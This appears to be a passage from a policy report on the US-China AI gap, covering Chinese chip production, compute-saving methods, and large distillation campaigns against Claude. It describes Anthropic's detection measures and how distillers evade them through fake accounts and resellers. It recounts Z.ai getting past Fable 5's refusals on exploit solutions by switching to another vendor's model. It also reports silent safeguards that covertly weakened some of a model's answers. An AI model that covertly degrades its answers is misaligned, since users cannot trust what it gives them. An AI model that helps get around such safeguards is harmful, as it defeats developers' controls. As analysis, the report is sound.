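| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | Under 4% in 2026, 6% at most |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |

Epoch's estimate gives good support to the 4% figure because it starts from the supply of memory instead of an assumed number of chips.

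Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other Chinese and American chipmakers. Huawei accounted for about half of Chinese AI chip sales in 2025, according to IDC figures that Chan cites, while Epoch assumes it produces 80% of the country's AI computing power. Those shares would put China's total output at 5% to 8% of Nvidia's. But Nvidia accounts for at most two-thirds of the world's installed AI computing power, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). If its share of new production is similar, China's output is between 3% and 6% of the rest of the world's, so the two omissions roughly cancel out.

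Some forecasts sound far more optimistic about China. Forkast reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects Chinese companies to supply 55% of China's AI chip market by 2027 and to have more capacity than the country needs by 2028. This does not necessarily contradict McGuire, because a company can dominate a market that export controls have kept small. If Nvidia's sales there fell to zero, Huawei's share would rise even if it made no more chips. Other high figures count pieces of silicon rather than finished chips. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make 1.5 million pieces in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacks enough HBM.

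Nvidia also gives higher estimates of Chinese chip production, which helps its case that Washington should let it compete in China. The Wire China found that even by Nvidia's estimates, Huawei would produce far less than Nvidia.

Demand for Huawei's chips is strong. The company expects about $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. But part of that growth comes from higher prices. Epoch had assumed that a 950DT would cost $20,000, at which it would match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,000, the B300 offers nearly twice as much, though Chinese customers cannot legally buy one.

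Domestic production would therefore replace foreign chips slowly. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. At that rate, replacing the 1.9 million H100-equivalents from rented, smuggled and licensed chips would take about two years, and American computing power would keep growing in the meantime.

These comparisons use rated performance, and Huawei's chips do worse in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. Training a strong model on Chinese hardware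 is evidently possible now. Better software should help further, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees it as a way for China to narrow the difference in chip performance.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

*Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) argues that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up the Chinese chip industry in the long run. Beijing set a goal in 2014 of leading every major part of the industry by 2030, but Chan says it made self-sufficiency a priority only after Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC and then restricted AI chips and chipmaking tools. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies had 41% of it in 2025. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that once developers have rebuilt their software around Chinese chips, Nvidia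 may be unable to win them back even if the controls end.

Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme and a national chip investment fund years before the controls. It says Chinese chipmakers are still far behind despite that money. Leaders of the Chinese industry partly agree. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other chip companies called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak".

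Neither the start dates nor the low output of Chinese programmes shows whether the controls increased Chinese effort. A programme can start early and speed up later, and the controls may have increased effort while taking away the tools that would have made it productive. The domestic share of tool purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, which fits Chan's account. But Beijing had set a target of 30% and now requires new factory capacity to use at least half domestic equipment, so some of that rise might have happened without any controls.

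China's response when Washington loosens the rules would be better evidence. If Chinese companies then order fewer Huawei chips, or Beijing cuts its funding, the controls were driving much of the push for self-sufficiency. If nothing changes, Anthropic is right that Beijing would have pursued it anyway. The cases so far favour Anthropic's view. Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 after sales resumed in 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by August 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*), seven months after Washington opened the way for H200 sales. However, this is a weak test, because the controls may already have convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, in which case a brief loosening would not change its mind.

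The dispute matters little for a lead in 2028, because new factories and tools take years to develop. Epoch AI calculates that even on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The dispute matters much more for holding a lead into the 2030s. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits from 2030, which could give its chips the density of a much more advanced process without EUV machines. Export controls don't cover most of the equipment for bonding those layers. CSIS warns against assuming that China must follow ASML's path, and notes that experts doubted both DUV and EUV before they succeeded.

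### Methods that save compute

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. Three methods account for much of the saving.

**Mixture-of-experts models.** In an ordinary, or dense, model, every parameter helps to process every token, which is a word or part of a word. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters among many small networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reported that V2, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, cost 42.5% less to train per token than its previous dense model and performed better. At the best-guess rate of progress in methods, a saving of that size equals about three months of progress.

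A language model's attention layers normally compare each new token with every earlier one, so long documents take a lot of computation. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses a small, fast component to score the earlier tokens, then applies full attention only to the 2,048 that score highest, which is less than 2% of a 128,000-token document. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it introduced the method in September 2025. Moonshot's Kimi Linear replaces three out of every four attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text. Moonshot reported that this reduced the memory needed for earlier text by up to 75% and made the model up to six times faster at a million tokens.

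Chinese developers can get more out of their chips by using less precise numbers. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Nvidia's chips can process the 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and DeepSeek found that the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Moonshot used 4-bit numbers for running Kimi K2 Thinking and reported about double the speed. But very low precision can make a model worse. The method also depends on the hardware, and Huawei's 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit floating-point numbers DeepSeek used.

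### Can methods replace chips?

Better algorithms can both multiply compute and substitute for it, though Anthropic calls them "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". If a new method halves the compute that a model needs, a developer with half the chips can train the same model. The effect on the lead depends on whether the rival with more chips can also use the method.

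American developers can usually match Chinese gains in efficiency. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, and American developers also have their own work on sparse models and low precision. When both sides double their efficiency, the American advantage in effective compute stays the same. To cancel out a fivefold advantage in chips, Chinese developers would need methods about eight months ahead of American ones, at the best-guess rate of improvement. Nothing in the available evidence suggests that they have such a lead, but American companies publish too little for anyone to be sure.

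Anthropic's other point, that discovering methods takes compute, is only partly convincing. DeepSeek developed some of the field's most influential efficiency methods with far fewer chips than its American rivals, and Chan thinks the shortage pushed Chinese companies in this direction. But many of these methods mainly make models cheaper to run and do less to raise the limit of what they can do. They are still valuable in China, because methods that use less memory ease the HBM shortage and free chips for research.

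DeepSeek's efficient methods did not fully make up for having less compute. In its V3.2 report, the company attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than the leading closed models, and proposes using more to close the gap.

### What Chinese developers say about compute

Other Chinese developers also say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers consumed most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

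McGuire says DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. Chinese executives have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, because it excuses weaker models and strengthens the case for letting them buy foreign chips. But they also act as if the shortage is real, buying Nvidia chips when they can, paying high prices on the black market and renting computing capacity abroad.

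### Energy, talent and the number of developers

China's abundant electricity does not make up for its shortage of chips. The country added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, and over four years it built as much capacity as the entire American grid has. Cheap power lets Huawei connect hundreds of weaker chips into one system that uses more electricity than an Nvidia system would. But even if Huawei's chips needed three times as much power as H100s for the same work, its whole output for 2026 would use less than 4 gigawatts, so China could already power far more chips than it can make. Electricity could matter more in the United States, where a shortage might leave some of the country's chip advantage unused.

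Talent is a more direct substitute for chips, since skilled researchers find methods that save compute. In 2022, according to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

China also has many more companies than the United States that can build strong models. Gul describes the American frontier as a contest among three companies and counts dozens of serious developers in China, including a phone maker and a food-delivery service. With so many trying different methods, one company's failure matters less and an unexpected advance is more likely. But they all compete for the same limited supply of chips.

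## What does training on a rival's model outputs transfer?

Distillation gives a weaker model a quick start on chosen skills, such as writing code with tools, but its developer still has to build the base model and do most of the later training. Judging by the measured gap between American and Chinese models, distillation probably gains the leading Chinese developers no more than about four months. That suggests a smaller role than the one described by three American security agencies, which call distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy.

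### How distillation works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The classic method trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of a stronger one, the teacher. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the teacher gives token k the probability p_k and the student gives it q_k, the student's loss is

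L = −Σ p_k log q_k, summed over all tokens k.

Training reduces this loss, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%. The student learns from that one word that Canberra is the right answer and that Sydney is a far more plausible mistake than Lima.

Companies that sell access to a model usually return only the text it generates. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out the classic method. The student can learn only from the token y that the teacher chose, with the loss −log q_y. If the teacher picks tokens in proportion to its probabilities, this loss averages out to L over many answers, so a customer can approximate the classic method by collecting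 enough text. But each answer carries less information than the full list of probabilities. A token with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen appears in about one answer in a thousand, while the full list includes it every time.

Developers most often use a rival's text for supervised fine-tuning. They send the rival's model a large set of prompts, throw out the bad answers and train their own model to reproduce the rest token by token. Answers that show the reasoning are more useful for training than bare results, which is why American companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning. When the rival's model uses tools such as a code editor, a record of the session also shows how it plans, reads error messages and tries again.

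A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, judging which ones deserve a reward. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a model has correctly converted an entire codebase to another programming language takes a highly capable model. This example comes from *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Developers also use teachers to remove duplicates and faulty reasoning from training data.

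In reinforcement learning, the student has to make its own attempts, because the training adjusts the probabilities of its own actions. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, and that another model's text cannot replace them. This limits what distillation can do for a modern model. Interconnects reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5 with one stage of fine-tuning and then three rounds of reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (beren, 2026), by a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, describes distilled text as mostly a "cold start" and credits reinforcement learning with the real leaps in capability.

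American AI companies also distil one another's models. According to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

### What students gain in experiments

In *The Distillation Game*, researchers trained a small Llama model with three billion parameters on worked solutions from three commercial American models. They compared the results with the untrained student and with a version that saw only questions and final answers:

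| Training data | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Questions and final answers | 3% | 11% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 52% | 12% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 16% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 55% | 15% |

*The Distillation Game* (2026) found that training on the teachers' reasoning raised scores on the easy problems by about 50 percentage points more than training on final answers alone. On the competition problems, the difference was between one and five points. This suggests that reasoning transfers well when the student can already nearly follow it. Some of the gain on easy problems may also come from learning the expected answer format, since a score of 1% is very low even for a small model.

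A student that is already capable gains much less. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.4% on competition mathematics problems before distillation from a larger Qwen model and 67.8% afterwards. Its coding score fell from 94.5% to 91.5%, while its conversation score rose slightly. Training on the teacher's final answers without the reasoning cut the mathematics score to 31.4%, apparently because the student stopped working through problems.

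Leading Chinese developers are closer to the second case, because their student models are strong before they train on Claude's outputs. But the Qwen teacher came from the same model family as its student and could teach it little. An American model has skills that a Chinese one lacks, so the gain could be larger. CNAS reports that Epoch AI has found meaningful improvements on specific benchmarks in publicly available distilled models.

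Anthropic says distillation transfers more than these experiments showed. It says its own research found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than Chinese developers collected. It also says that better reasoning carries over to subjects the exchanges barely covered, including biology and cyber operations. Its report gives no figures or test design for either claim. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of American AI companies, similarly describes distillation as transferring capabilities "with minimal performance loss". That description fits a company shrinking its own model with full access to the teacher's probabilities, but the two experiments show that it does not hold for every student and teacher.

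Choosing the right teacher is also hard. Lambert has seen training on a strong model's text make a student worse, and says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. None of these results comes from a student close to the size of Kimi K3, which has about a thousand times as many parameters as the Llama model. A direct test would require training a leading Chinese model twice, with and without the text from American models. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the base model nor the data.

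### The alleged campaigns

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning when R1 came out in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had used another 25,000 accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives the largest counts and covers seven Chinese companies.

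| Published | Developer | Period of activity | Exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 to 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million | 26–130 billion |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million | 7–34 billion |
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 | 0.3–1.5 billion |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 58–288 billion |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 302 billion–1.5 trillion |
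| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 46–230 billion |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 24–121 billion |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 7–34 billion |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.8–4 billion |

The two Alibaba figures cover some of the same weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Without the June figure, the total is about 206 million. Anthropic gave no counts for two other cases in September. It said SenseTime had bought other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, and that MiniMax had set up its own reseller through a shell company.

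DeepSeek's daily average in July was nearly six times the total that Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The totals leave out whatever Anthropic missed and most of what Chinese developers took from other American companies.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment details and request records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. No outsider has confirmed the numbers. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington research group worried about distillation, calls them provider-reported allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. But there is independent evidence that the practice is real. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher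 at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

The companies have said little in public. TechInformed reported no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax in February. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a June article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. It instead quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later. Distillation is common, as Tian says, but that does not address the charge that Alibaba used thousands of fake accounts to do it.

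The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six developers, including StepFun, and calls distillation the "core" of their strategy. The agencies say distillation gives these companies "significantly shorter" development times, but don't estimate by how much. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data.

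The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out in the second half of 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, though they date this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025.

Their claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also made, is doubtful too. Moonshot released K3 only five weeks after Fable 5, and Lambert thinks that left too little time for Fable to have had an effect. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot as mostly targeting the older Opus models. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's.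 Moonshot could still have added some Fable text late in training, but K3 probably owes more to Opus.

### How much text did they collect?

The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" of distillation that it is important. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would total 32 to 160 billion tokens if each contained 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion.

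The February total of 32 to 160 billion tokens is small compared with the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training. It would be between 0.2% and 0.8% of a 20-trillion-token pretraining set. Fine-tuning uses far less text. Stanford's Alpaca, an early imitation of a commercial chatbot from 2023, used about 10 million tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*. Tülu 3 used about 500 million in 2024, and OpenThoughts 3, a set of reasoning examples, reached about 10 billion in 2025. Lambert's team used 20 billion for Olmo 3, so the February total is 1.6 to eight times as large.

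The companies obtained very different amounts. DeepSeek had 1% of the exchanges, worth 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens even on Lambert's assumption, and Lambert expected this amount to have a negligible effect on its next model. CNAS writes that even a third of Lambert's estimated total of 150 to 400 billion tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning data, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times as much, and DeepSeek obtained far less than a third.

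By the summer, the volumes were also large enough to matter in earlier stages of training. The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, or 0.4 to 1.9 trillion tokens, equal to 2% to 10% of a 20-trillion-token pretraining set.

Not all of this necessarily became training text. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude partly to answer their own customers' requests, and that Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. A model working through a long coding task may also receive the whole history of the task again at each step, so the same passage can appear in dozens of exchanges.

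Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, since the American company's chips generate the text. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, and training on one takes about six. Generating 160 billion tokens with a teacher the same size as the student therefore takes as much arithmetic as training the student on 53 billion tokens, or 0.3% of a 20-trillion-token training run. With a teacher ten times as large, the figure is 2.7%. At the top of the range for the September campaigns, the figures are 3% for the same-size teacher and 32% for the larger one. Those exchanges were split among several companies, but Alibaba's saving in compute could have been considerable by then.

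### How many months does it save?

The simple model of the lead gives a rough ceiling on how much time distillation could have saved. For a sevenfold American advantage in compute, it predicts a lag of 8.6 months if methods improve threefold a year, or six months if they improve tenfold. The shortest gap on Epoch's index between January and August 2026 was about four and a half months. If distillation explained the whole difference, it would have saved about four months in the first case and one and a half in the second.

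That is a lot to credit to distillation, because the difference also includes anything else Chinese developers did unusually well. To save four months at the slower rate of progress, distilled text would have to help a developer as much as having 2.5 times the compute. To save six months at the faster rate, it would have to help as much as having seven times the compute. Good examples might achieve something like that for one skill a developer had neglected, but it's hard to see how they could do so for every skill when most of the training comes afterwards. The ceiling would be higher if methods were improving more slowly than threefold a year.

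The timing also counts against a very large effect. SCSP's chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows the Chinese deficit falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by that November. The largest distillation campaigns on record came in 2026, after most of the catching up. The distillation volume Anthropic reported rose more than tenfold between February and September, but the gap did not shrink to match. In December, Lambert (2026) still put the best Chinese open-weight models four to six months behind in *Interconnects*. But the American lead might have grown over the same period if distillation had stopped.

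SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation", because benchmark scores don't show whether Chinese companies engineered their models' skills or copied them. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Lambert does not consider distillation a crucial factor and expects its effect to shrink as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. Lambert has a professional interest in open models, which strict rules against distillation could hurt, but still wants American companies to stop the abuse of their systems.

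CNAS makes the best case for a large effect, arguing that capable companies in a highly competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it did not help. A model that starts reinforcement learning with better examples can solve harder problems, so it also learns more from that stage. And once one Chinese developer has trained a skill into its model and published the weights, others can distil from that model without using an American one.

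The first argument is weaker than it seems, because companies will use a cheap method even if it helps only a little, and beren says developers prefer distillation because hiring people to write examples is slow and expensive. The point about better starting examples is stronger, though no public experiment has measured it at scale. The third argument also weakens the case for blocking access, because a skill that has already spread through Chinese open models will stay in China after American companies cut off access.

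Sokhansanj, a legal researcher, argues the opposite, citing DeepSeek, which built some of China's best models with the fewest recorded exchanges. The argument was good in July and still applies to V4, which came out in April. But Anthropic's later figures show DeepSeek collecting text on a much larger scale, and DeepSeek may also have taken more from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

Chinese companies may also catch up quickly for other reasons. People in the industry told the newsletter writer aiproem that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and its competitors close the remaining gap with their own later training (*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*). Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, thinks Moonshot's researchers are probably as skilled as those at the leading American companies and lack only compute and customers.

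If Chinese companies lost access to American outputs, they would find substitutes. beren sees no shortage of Chinese experts who could write training examples, though CNAS notes that the industry for hiring them is underdeveloped. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a "temporary setback" that would hurt independent developers such as Moonshot more than large technology companies with their own data. Any lead gained from a cut-off would therefore shrink, so blocking distillation is a weak basis for a lasting one.

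### What cyber skills reveal

Distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general and agentic tests but badly on cyber attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's outputs, the data would have contained plenty of programming but almost no exploits, which would have left K3 weaker at attacks.

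This explanation conflicts with Anthropic's claim that distilled reasoning carries over to cyber operations even when the exchanges contain little about them. The two could both be partly true if K3 would have been even weaker without Claude. But the scores could also reflect Moonshot's priorities, since it sells a model for office work and coding and may have used little of its scarce compute to train the model on attacks. CNAS says that either distillation or limited resources would explain the wider pattern, in which Chinese models do well in science and programming but worse on abstract puzzles.

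According to Anthropic, Z.ai researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges before the company released GLM-5.3. They first tried to collect solutions from Fable 5, it says, but its safeguards spoiled the results, so they used another American company's model instead. In October, Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the cyber ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

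The sequence suggests that a developer can gain a specific skill within months by targeting it. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the copied solutions, because Z.ai could also have used the same challenges for reinforcement learning without a teacher model. If most of the gain came from targeted copying, Moonshot could fix K3's weakness in cyber operations fairly quickly.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

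A student model that only copies its teacher won't surpass it, because the training loss is lowest when the two models behave identically. Developers can get past this limit by training only on the teacher's best outputs. Suppose a teacher solves each problem of a certain kind 40% of the time. If a developer collects five attempts at each problem and keeps only the correct ones, it will have a solution to about 92% of the problems (1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92). A student trained on those solutions may become more reliable than the teacher. Combining the best work of several teachers has a similar effect. But if no teacher ever solves a problem, the student has to find the solution through its own reinforcement learning.

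A model distilled from another can surpass it. Lambert recalls that a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, probably 3.5, was better than the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. Chinese developers are in a worse position because they see only the text that American companies sell. Lambert considers it unlikely, though possible, that they will overtake the American frontier through distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats training on a rival's outputs as mainly a way to catch up, and argues that overtaking depends on a developer's own innovations, which usually come from companies with more compute.

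A lab also can't train on the outputs of a rival's model until it has access to that model. The delay can be very short once a model is on sale. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. But Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview, which it never offered to the general public.

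## Can access to model outputs be restricted in practice?

American developers can make their models slower and more expensive to copy, but they can't stop copying altogether while they sell access to the public. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the amount of data that distillers extract from Claude by 90% to 99%. That reduction mainly applies to Claude's hidden reasoning, and distillers can still collect ordinary answers or turn to companies with weaker defences. By mid-November Congress had not passed its main bill against unauthorised distillation. The US government's one attempt to restrict access to models by nationality also cut off American users.

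### Identity and region checks

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it can enforce that rule only if it knows who each customer is. In February 2026 Anthropic said that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so it tightened verification there. Honest students, researchers and founders now have to prove more about themselves to get access.

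The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for breaches of all kinds, and the 24,000 accounts in its February report on distillation would make up less than 2% of that total. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Stricter checks evidently did not keep distillers out, since Anthropic detected far more distillation the following summer.

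### Detecting coordinated accounts

A single request from a distiller can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. It also shares what it learns with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

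This approach has produced clearer results than checks at sign-up. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was closing some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. A quick ban limits how much text each account can collect, but a reseller with thousands of spare accounts can replace many banned ones.

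Restrictions on model outputs affect ordinary users mainly through false alarms. Anthropic runs an automatic filter that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of honest requests. Even that rate can affect many people, because honest requests far outnumber dishonest ones. If one request in 1,000 came from a distiller and the filter caught 90% of those, it would block 900 requests from distillers in every million. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also block 999 from honest users. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block, so a few honest customers pay for answers they never receive.

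### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic has tested how much protection it gets from showing customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning. 许 reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The summaries clearly gave some protection, but without the student's score before training, it's impossible to tell how much of the benefit of training they removed. A developer can evidently still train a good coding model on summaries, since 71.8% is close to the 74% that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same benchmark, although the two tests may have used different set-ups.

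Customers who build software on Claude receive its reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with their next request so that the model can pick up where it left off. Anthropic now checks that this reasoning comes back with the conversation that produced it. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's help page for developers, says the check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because new accounts show the most abuse. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, which makes stolen or resold transcripts less valuable.

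The burden falls mostly on software developers. They have to change programs that shorten or rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, or those programs get an error. Developers can instead let the model continue without its earlier reasoning, but it may then use many more tokens, which they pay for. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything. Customers who can't read the reasoning also find it harder to check how the model reached its answer.

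Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data. In Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company's wording is narrower and refers to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". Anthropic is the only source for the figure, which excludes any extraction the company did not detect.

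Even if the reduction applied to all text, it might not be enough. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in September involved an estimated 0.4 to 1.9 trillion tokens. A 90% cut would leave 40 to 190 billion, more than the 20 billion that Nathan Lambert's team used to fine-tune Olmo 3. A 99% cut would be a real obstacle, because it would leave 4 to 19 billion for several companies to divide.

### Altering and marking the text

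Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. These aims conflict because a clear and correct explanation helps a student model as well as a person. Training on some outputs can harm a student model. In the *DistillGuard* experiment, a student trained on bare answers became much worse at mathematics. But a developer that tests its models would notice such a drop and discard the data.

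Hidden changes also reduce trust, because customers who know that a developer may secretly weaken its answers can't tell whether a poor answer is a mistake or deliberate. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic would change the user's prompt or adjust the model itself, without telling users when this happened. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the passage discussed in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. The safeguard was separate from Anthropic's defences against distillation, which were visible to users. Within days the company apologised and switched to visible safeguards. It called the hidden ones "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2026).

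Watermarks are meant to prove copying after the fact. In one design, a secret key marks half of the model's vocabulary as favoured, with a different half for each word it writes, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often than chance. Another model trained on enough of this text may learn the same preference. If it uses favoured words 51% of the time instead of 50%, the difference would be too small to notice in a single answer. Over n words, the expected excess is 0.01n, while random variation is typically about 0.5√n. At 100,000 words the excess is 1,000 and the random variation about 158, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Ordinary users would barely notice the preference, but text that has to be exact, such as code, leaves less room for it.

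Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government was finding "watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Bessent may have meant deliberate watermarks or only telltale habits, such as a Chinese model introducing itself as Claude. Either would be evidence that a company trained on text from American models, but wouldn't show how the company got that text, since Claude's answers also appear on public websites.

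### Why text still gets out

Resellers are the largest known source of leakage. They control many accounts and sell access to people the developer won't serve. Distillation through resellers is hard to detect because they mix distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers and spread them across several cloud platforms. Shared subscriptions cause a similar problem on a smaller scale, since the developer sees one account and not the people sharing it.

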